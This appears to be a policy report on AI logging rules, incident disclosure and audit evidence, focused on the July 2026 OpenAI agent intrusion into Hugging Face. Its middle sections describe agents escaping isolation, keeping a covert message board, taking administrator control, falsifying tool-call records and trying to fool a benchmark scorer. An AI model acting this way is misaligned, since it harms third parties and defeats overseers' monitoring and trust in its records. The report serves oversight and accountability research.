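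The provider still chooses which events to log, but it must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also justify the accuracy of its timestamps and any limits it sets for privacy or storage, and specify what happens if the log's memory fills up. For the promotion software, an authority could therefore ask why the supplier logged each recommendation but not whether a manager had opened the supervisor's file. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

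*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes the draft's rules on what logs contain and who may receive them. Log entries would include error details, recovery attempts, timestamps and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Third parties could receive logs only if they had permission and could guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, varies its traceability requirements with the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until people can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months. The provider must also keep reassessing which events to log.

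The draft counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. This definition would have helped with the refund, because software that followed it could record "no approval received" before the payment, where the default trace contained only a gap of 4.15 seconds.

The draft's definition of traceability may be too narrow to help someone the system has harmed. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A promotion system could meet both conditions and still recommend the wrong person for a supervisor job, and the log might not show why.

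### The standards are not ready

In June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. DIN, the German standards body, gives the international version of ISO/IEC 24970 a 2026 number on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but still labels the European version a final draft. The planned European publication dates are 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, about six months before the logging duties begin.

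Neither draft logging standard had received legal recognition by late 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first AI Act standard the Commission cited in the Official Journal was EN 18286, which covers quality management. Following the draft logging standards today may be good engineering, but it gives a provider no presumption of compliance with Article 12.

The European standards bodies have tried to speed up work on AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that these standards can skip the formal vote if the enquiry has a positive result. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version, so a known weakness could remain in the first one. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman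 asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent.

### A practical reading from Spain

Until the standards are final, companies can use a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). The guide came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies practise complying with help from authorities. Its December 2025 edition was published before the new dates were set.

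AESIA's approach starts with the three purposes in Article 12. A provider reviews its measures against each risk and decides whether it needs a record to show that a particular event occurred. It does the same for the information needed for post-market monitoring and human oversight. For each record, it then sets the objective, the fields and the person responsible. It repeats this process when the system or its context changes.

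The guide lists 19 kinds of information that a record often contains, including the model version and its settings, the source of the input, the output, and links to other records. It also works through examples, one of which is an employee-promotion system. Those records contain:

- the time of each action and the user who took it;
- the candidates' profiles, scores and assessors' comments;
- the decision and its justification;
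- alerts about possible discrimination, such as frequent promotion of one gender or ethnic group.

With these records, an authority could compare the reason given for a supervisor's promotion with the scores of all eight candidates. The wording of Article 12 does not guarantee that it could do this. To send alerts about ethnic patterns, however, the software needs data on employees' ethnicity, which EU data-protection law treats as especially sensitive.

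Another example, an insulin-delivery system, records the patient's blood glucose before and after each dose, so the log contains the outcome as well as the system's action. The equivalent for the refund agent would be to store the bank's confirmation beside the payment call.

AESIA also recommends logging who opens the records, from where and with what permission. Staff should authorise and document every deletion, and they may not destroy records involved in legal proceedings without permission. In one of its examples, someone outside the team that develops or administers the system captures the records, which could make it harder to hide a mistake. But the guide relies mainly on access controls and backup storage to protect the records' integrity. It does not suggest giving an outsider a copy of the latest hash, so a company that followed the guide could still rewrite its own log.

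### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties, and the Commission's AI Office has enforced them since August 2026.

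The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and impose fines. By 9 October 2026, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests concern possible copyright infringement as well as safety. The Commission can fine a company up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for inadequate safeguards.

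The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had attacked other organisations during tests. As Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A company can answer such questions with a written account instead of a transcript. The Commission can request further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include logs. But the AI Act's six-month retention rules apply to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such, so a developer may have deleted the transcripts of an internal test before the Commission requests them.

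Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to develop the capacity to check those claims, including those about evaluation results.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, although these could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

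### Do the duties cover models that stay inside the company?

OpenAI says that an internal research model carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that this exposes a gap in the Act, because the duty to report serious incidents begins once a provider places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this one. The Act's general exemption for research, testing and development before release supports this reading.

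However, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. If the same company already sells other models with systemic risk, the Commission could arguably treat a dangerous internal test as a breach of that duty. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research despite the research exemption.

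This argument is stronger for risk assessment than for incident reports. A company could have a duty to reduce risks during development but no clear duty to report an incident that involved only an unreleased model. If a released model was also involved in the same attack, the company would have a weaker case for not reporting it, since the reporting duty covers that model.

Despite the gap, both companies told the Commission about these incidents before the public knew, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The dispute matters more for a company that would rather say nothing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces, including what engineers asked and what the agents did. Article 55 does not require this, even for released models.

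### State laws and voluntary pledges in the United States

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Incident reports must also state whether the incident involved internal use.

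The incident report can be short. It gives the date, why the incident qualifies, and a plain description of what happened. The developer does not have to attach prompts, tool calls or reasoning, so the state receives enough to open an inquiry but not enough to check the developer's account.

SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. One clause covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, the break-in would probably have to qualify under a different clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls or monitoring. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

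New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). If a developer with duties in both states confirmed a qualifying incident at noon on 1 March 2027, it would have to report to New York by noon on 4 March and to California by 16 March. An early report can help contain an attack, but after three days a company may know little about the cause.

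Voluntary commitments could give outsiders more detailed records. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The auditor therefore has no legal power under the accord to demand a log that a company withholds.

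Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to third-party evaluators embedded in its work, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this (ANI, September 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Evaluators inside a company could read raw transcripts before the company decides whether an incident is reportable. The value of their access depends on which systems they can search, whether they can keep copies, and whether they can publish findings without the company's consent.

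| Instrument | What leaves the company | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The public | The model report is due by release |
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| SB 53 | Short incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
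| SB 53 | Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Incident report | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Whatever the company shows its auditor | External auditor | No legal deadline |
| Evaluator pledges | Whatever the company lets evaluators see | Embedded evaluators | During development, if the company allows it |

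### Who receives what

Of these recipients, only the EU's national authorities have an explicit legal right to a system's automatically generated logs, and only for high-risk systems. A supervisor who loses a promotion can seek an explanation under Article 86 and a copy of their personal data under data-protection law, but neither right guarantees the full log. The AI Act's logging rules give neither the customer nor the authorities a right to logs of the 180-euro refund.

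| Recipient | Raw logs | Summary or explanation | Incident notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authority, high-risk system | Yes, on reasoned request, if under the provider's control | Yes, technical documentation on request | Yes |
| European Commission, general-purpose model with systemic risk | Possible, if it requests them and they still exist | Yes, on request | Yes, but disputed for models never placed on the market |
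| Provider of a high-risk system, from its deployer | Only if the contract or system design provides for it | Only if the deployer shares it | Yes |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No automatic right | Yes, on risks from internal use | Yes |
| New York's oversight office | No automatic right | Yes, company disclosures | Yes, from 2027 |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees | No legal right |
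| Embedded evaluator | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees | No legal right |
| Person affected by a high-risk decision | No, apart from a possible copy of personal data | Yes, in cases covered by Article 86 | No general right |
| The public | Nothing | Safety frameworks and model reports under SB 53 | No general right |
| Customer of the refund agent, under the AI Act | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

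## What have outside investigators received after real incidents?

Outside investigators rarely have a legal right to an AI company's transcripts, so they depend on what the company agrees to share. The best-documented example followed a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents run by OpenAI carried out the attack, and researchers from two outside organisations later read a large part of the agents' own records.

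The attack came from an internal evaluation rather than a product. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of the activity. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is available to customers but ran without its usual classifiers in this evaluation. The incident therefore can't show how often a customer's agent would attack another company, but it does show which records existed, who noticed them, and what outsiders received afterwards.

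### The early alerts

The agents were supposed to work in isolation but shared an internal server that supplied software packages. From 12 May, agents in training runs used it to leave one another messages. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using this message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access. That was 46 days before the intrusion, and OpenAI's report mentions no response to the team's discovery.

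On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for network services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

A second alert came on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable. This time responders found an unauthorised account and signs that agents had taken administrator-level control. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported a flaw to the software's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

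According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware at that time of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Yet responders had already found the board on 27 June, eight days before the second alert. A more sensitive detector would not have delivered that information to the people who needed it.

The agents' written reasoning could have provided another warning. OpenAI had this text, but it had mainly monitored such reasoning in internal coding work rather than in research runs. The company says that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate was made in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say how many false alerts the monitor would raise in an ordinary week. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the run. Under OpenAI's new procedure,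 staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### How the two companies found the connection

An agent first obtained internal configuration data from a Hugging Face server on 11 July at 04:38 UTC. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with a system that uses language models to sort security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents. But the company did not know which model the agents used, and thought it might be an openly released model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the attack on 20 July without naming OpenAI.

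Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, but when staff submitted it to commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Staff then analyzed the log with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own hardware. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days, and that running the model locally kept stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

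A later Hugging Face timeline counts about 17,600 recovered actions, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators reconstructed these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a separate environment for running programs. Hugging Face's reconstruction therefore depended on records the attacker left behind, and a more careful attacker might have left fewer.

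On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, its monitoring tool raised a new alert about unusual activity linked to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, but nobody at OpenAI had yet connected that activity with Hugging Face.

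The connection came on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company had part of the evidence, and the shared identifiers let them match the two parts. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

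### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in three outside researchers, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, use they valued at roughly $400,000. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI then invited the researchers back twice, which made six days in total:

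| Visit | What changed | Model capacity for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | First work with about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion | 40 million tokens a minute |
| 5–6 August | Questions about how OpenAI had built the datasets; more experiments | 180 million tokens a minute |
| 15–16 August | A broader set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by searching for contact with the main message board | 400 million tokens a minute |

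The two overlapping sets contain about 1,300 transcripts in total, all with the model's raw reasoning. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The broader set let METR report that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them, about 58 percent, joined the attack. A set chosen for signs of intrusion can't show how many agents found the board and stayed out of the attack, because it consists mostly of agents that took part. From the extra data, the investigators also learned on the third visit that a recurring term in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent.

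The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request each dataset. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the missing times and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates are good enough to show activity rising and falling over hours, but they are less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first when the actions were close together.

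### What was missing from the data

To test how complete the transcripts were, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had posted them. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so they contained only a bit over 90 percent of that activity.

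The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. If the transcripts cover 90 percent of them, about 6,300 messages have no matching action that an investigator could read in context. With a sample of 100, the 90 percent figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

The agents also communicated elsewhere, including through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication on the package server, a figure METR finds plausible but did not check carefully. There is no equally firm figure for the outside services, but METR's searches suggest they carried a small minority of the messages.

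The board's contents also may not have been intact. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had regained administrator-level control of the server. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had changed the copy in any important way. But its transcripts end before the last and deepest compromise of OpenAI's own systems, so it could not check what happened then.

About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified tool-call records. A signature could have preserved those records but not exposed them as false. OpenAI says no manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if those logs were separate from the transcripts METR received. OpenAI does not explain the difference in its report, which METR did not see before publishing its own.

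### AI agents as readers

Three people could not read this material in six days. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about 975 million words, assuming three words for every four tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an act it described was deceptive.

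GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. METR found no case in which it lied during the analysis but could not rule this out. A second model from another company would have been a useful check, unless its safety filters had blocked the work, as happened at Hugging Face.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Ordinary code can count the messages on a board, and a person can check a sample. Accounts of the agents' goals depend on a long chain of reading and summary, and the published reports differ on what those goals were. In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face says that, as far as it could infer, the agent expected to find the benchmark's reference solutions on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI also describes an attempt to steal solutions. By contrast,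 METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

All three accounts describe cheating, but they imply different repairs. If agents were looking for answers, OpenAI should protect the answers better. If they were trying to fool the scorer after receiving impossible tasks, it should find and remove those tasks. OpenAI's figures partly support METR's emphasis. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

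### The limits that OpenAI set

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. METR agreed to answer seven questions, about matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement left out several others:

- whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern;
- how it had developed in training;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
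- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned its repairs.

As a result, only OpenAI has published an explanation of why the alerts on 27 June and 5 July did not end the evaluations. The company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike's role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers, and its conclusions reach the public through OpenAI's report.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text. The private report had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details about transcript length and the research model's training. METR says that, apart from the cases it notes, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

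| Record | METR and Redwood | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files | Selected examples |
| Raw reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | Up to thirty excerpts, plus paraphrases |
| Times of agents' actions | Estimates, checked against 20 exact times | A timeline of key events from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's handling of its alerts | Outside the agreed questions | OpenAI's own account |
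| The research model | No access | No access |

In late July, eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* noted that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to publish the agents' traces. The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’: Hugging Face CEO demands answers from OpenAI* cited a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and alerted the FBI.

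METR's account of working with OpenAI is much warmer. METR calls the company "very forthcoming", credits it with supplying more data when the investigators raised problems, and describes the exercise as an excellent precedent. But METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators knew that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims.

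The praise is for OpenAI giving three investigators far more than any law guaranteed them, and the criticism is for giving other researchers very little to check. The return visits led to substantial revisions of the report, which is good evidence of cooperation. They also show how much the first result depended on which data OpenAI chose. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, METR would have based its published report on 285 selected transcripts.

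### Delays in three cases

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

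OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites that summer, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026). They accessed a portal for Medicare, a US public health insurance programme, on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
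| First event | 11 July | April | 18 June |
| First signal | About 26 May; first security alert on 27 June | — | — |
| Attribution | 20 July | — | — |
| Notification | 20 July, to Hugging Face | — | 10 September, to the government |
| Publication by the developer | 21 July | 30 July | By 25 September |
| First event to notification | 9 days | — | 84 days |
| First event to publication | 10 days | 91 to 120 days | At most 99 days |

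The range for Anthropic covers a first breach on any day in April. The Hugging Face figures depend on which event counts as the first. OpenAI's agents used exposed access tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but counting from that day would add 46 days to both delays. The security alert on 27 June came 14 days before the intrusion, so part of the delay in that case was the time between noticing a problem and recognising what it meant.

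Hugging Face's delay was short partly because it detected the intrusion itself. It published a notice before OpenAI knew of any link, which gave OpenAI something to compare its evidence with. An organisation that has not noticed a breach must wait for the developer to tell it. If it deletes access logs after 30 days and the developer notifies it on day 84, its records of the first day have been gone for 54 days, and it cannot check the developer's account against them.

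### What carries over to deployed systems

The rate of misbehaviour in these runs is a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI says that when it repeated the tests with its products' instructions and harness, agents became far less likely to compromise other systems, and that the reduction could exceed a factor of 100. It also says that its product's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and METR's agreed scope did not include assessing the company's safeguards.

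The same problems with records arise in other cases. If the retailer's refund agent starts sending money to another shop's customer, that shop may notice first. It would not be able to tell which company's agent was responsible until someone found an identifier that both companies had recorded.

The retailer could also repeat OpenAI's mistake with its own alerts. One employee might record that the agent is using an unauthorised account, and another might later treat the resulting overload as a routine outage, fix the server and restart the agent. Keeping a shared incident record of findings about each agent would reduce this risk and take little effort.

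### Should companies have to publish the traces?

On 25 July, Hugging Face CEO Clem Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces so that "the entire research community can study what happened". OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after its review. The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* reports that Delangue then began calling for the legal duty described earlier.

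The disagreement about the agents' motives is a good reason to publish their full reasoning. Other researchers could reread it with different models to test whether METR's analysis agents had misled METR. They could also look for warning signs that OpenAI's monitors should have caught. With thirty excerpts and some paraphrases, outsiders can judge whether METR's interpretation is plausible but not whether the excerpts are typical.

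Security is the most immediate objection, because the agents posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board. eWeek suggests removing credentials and details of exploitable flaws, which researchers would not need to study the agents' behaviour. Automatic redaction would miss some credentials, but these would be harmless once the affected companies had replaced them. Details of a software flaw also become less dangerous after its users have installed a fix. Both risks are therefore better reasons for a delay than for permanent secrecy.

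Confidentiality concerns last longer. The traces may contain data taken from Hugging Face and its users, and information about other affected services, one of which OpenAI does not name. Hugging Face can consent to the release of only its own material. OpenAI's intellectual property claim also lasts longer than a password, but it is a weaker reason to withhold evidence from an investigator who has promised confidentiality.

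*Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, proposes requiring companies to give independent investigators enough evidence to reconstruct a serious incident, while allowing public reports to omit sensitive details. METR's investigation came close to this, except that OpenAI took part voluntarily and set the limits. A rule would add the most if it let the investigator choose the questions and the dates. It could also require the company to immediately send each victim a record of the events on that victim's own systems, with times and identifiers, before anyone decides what to make public.

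The law is unsettled. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House's AI framework included no process for public incident reporting.

Delangue later sounded less interested in new rules. Asked in September about penalties for AI cyberattacks, he said existing law might be enough if authorities enforced and adapted it. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026), a conservative commentary, presents this as an argument against a new regulatory system. But penalties don't replace a duty to disclose. Authorities can't punish an attack until someone identifies who was responsible, and in this case that took evidence from OpenAI's own files.

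Voluntary publication sometimes works without either. In October 2026, agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, to find benchmark answers that did not exist. Both organisations published reports on the same day, and Trajectory described its own lapses in oversight. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that they were open because each was certain the other would publish. That pressure depends on both sides knowing about the incident and who caused it. When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew that the agents in that incident were OpenAI's.

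## What can an auditor conclude from the records received?

By 16 July 2026, Hugging Face could tell from its records what the intruding agents had done on its servers. It could not tell from them why the agents had attacked or how often such agents break into other companies. Establishing what happened, why it happened and how often it happens requires different kinds of evidence. In the refund case, an auditor might ask whether a supervisor approved the 180 euros, how many of the month's refunds went out without approval, and what made the agent propose that amount. A complete record of that one refund can settle whether a supervisor approved it, but it is little help with the other two questions.

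### When a record can answer a question about one case

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a July 2026 technical report by Jeroen Janssen, sets out a test for yes-or-no questions about particular events. The test does not cover judgements about a system's behaviour across many cases, such as whether it is fair or robust.

In Janssen's definition, a record answers a question if some procedure can reliably work out the answer from the record's content. No procedure can do this if two histories with opposite answers would have left the same record. The criterion is that the record must contain both of these:

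- **A classification of the events in the relevant legal category**, such as "health data" or "external recipient".
- **The relation on which the answer depends**, such as which document a message drew on, or whether a permission was still valid when the agent used it.

Janssen tests the criterion on four questions. For each, he starts with a bare log, which records each action, its time and whether the system permitted it.

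| Question | What a bare log lacks | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The category of the data, and whether the channel led outside | The log lists a message to the courier but not that it mentioned a customer's hospital stay |
| Was a human able to intervene? | Who had the authority to stop the action, and how long they had | The log lists a payment but not whether anyone could have blocked it |
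| Did the information barrier hold? | Where the information came from, and which side of the barrier each party was on | The log lists a supplier's price quote being opened and an email to a rival supplier, but not whether the email used the quote |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | When someone granted, limited or withdrew the permission | The log lists a refund but not that a manager had withdrawn the agent's permission an hour earlier |

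Janssen's longest example is an information barrier between two agents in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read files in a deal room, which contain confidential, market-moving information. Agent B is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Suppose the log records that A read a file at 09:00 and B sent a message at 09:05. Both actions were permitted. The barrier failed only if B's message contained information derived from A's file, and an auditor can't determine that from these two entries because they would be the same either way.

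An auditor can answer the question only if the record links the file to the message and labels the deal room as confidential and the trading desk as a forbidden recipient. Without the labels, an auditor could trace text from a folder to a channel but would not know that this was a breach. The link is lost if an agent summarises the file without keeping track of its source, or if a person copies information from one screen to another.

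### Could a person have stopped the refund?

The default refund trace has only an unexplained gap before the payment, so it cannot answer this question. Adding the supervisor's click helps, but the auditor still needs to know:

- whether the supervisor's role allowed her to reject or change a refund that day;
- whether the harness was waiting for her decision or would have paid without it;
- when the proposal appeared on her screen, and what information came with it.

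If the harness waits for a supervisor to decide, she had as long as she wanted and used four seconds. If it pays automatically after five seconds, she had five seconds to read the order, check the deduction and click "reject", which is probably too little. The recorded times would be identical in both cases, so the retailer has to keep the harness settings in force that day along with the events.

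With all of this, the auditor could find that the supervisor was able to stop the payment, though not that she read the order.

### Which permission covered the action?

The question about delegated authority is harder to answer when an agent holds several permissions. Suppose one manager lets the refund agent refund customers for damaged kettles, and another lets it do so for late deliveries. The first manager withdraws her permission on Tuesday. On Wednesday the agent refunds a customer whose kettle arrived both late and damaged. The refund was authorised if the agent acted on the second permission and unauthorised if it acted on the first, but an ordinary log entry would look the same in both cases.

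Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that if no field connects events to permissions, an investigator can match them in more than one way that fits the log. Traces do not solve the problem, because one permission can cover several traces and one trace can involve several permissions.

The paper's six-event example does not work as printed. It divides the events in two ways, by trace and by tool, but the two divisions are identical because all the file-storage events belong to the same trace. Moving one of those events to the other trace would fix the example, and the proof does not depend on the example. The paper's proposed remedy is a gateway that attaches the permission's identifier to each tool call as it happens and records when one agent passes a permission to another.

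### What the criterion leaves open

A record can meet Janssen's criterion and still be false or incomplete. If the retailer's software labels every click "human review", including clicks by an automated script, the records of the script's clicks contain a false classification. Janssen therefore claims only that the two elements are necessary.

A more basic objection is that the criterion may be trivial. Janssen accepts that it would be if companies' existing records contained both elements, but the default trace and the small company that could not identify its overseers suggest that many do not. It is also close to true by definition that a record without the decisive fact cannot establish it. The criterion is most useful before an incident, when a company can still check whether its software records the facts needed to answer a particular question.

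Janssen has designed an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of practitioners would receive the same cases. The first would get an action log, the second would also get a graph of where information came from, and the third would get both plus the legal categories. They would answer each question with yes, no or "cannot determine". If the panel with only the log did as well as the panel with everything, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. The July 2026 report has no results because no participants had been recruited.

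### From one refund to every refund

Companies usually make claims about all their cases, for example that a supervisor approves every refund above 150 euros. Zhao and colleagues argue that an auditor can check such a claim only after someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The possible verdicts are "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable".

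In the worked example, an invented firm says that a person approves every external email. Its policy requires the agent to get permission from a separate authorisation server before sending an attachment. For one email, the agent's own chat window recorded a confirmation click, but the server's complete log held no permission, so that single email contradicts the claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour had been lost in a storage migration. The auditor should report that case as "undecidable", because the permission may have existed, and report the lost log as a separate fault.

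Contradicting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. The retailer has complete records for 14,000 of the month's 20,000 large refunds. If the auditor proves that one of them lacked approval, the claim that every large refund had approval is false. If all 14,000 had approval, the auditor still cannot tell whether the claim is true until the retailer accounts for the other 6,000.

### How often does something happen?

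An auditor who cannot check every case can still estimate a rate. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 interactions, chosen at random from the month's 1,000,000, and finds no violations. If the true rate of violations is r, the chance of this result is

(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰.

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For a sample of n interactions, this means solving

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

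Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3 / n.

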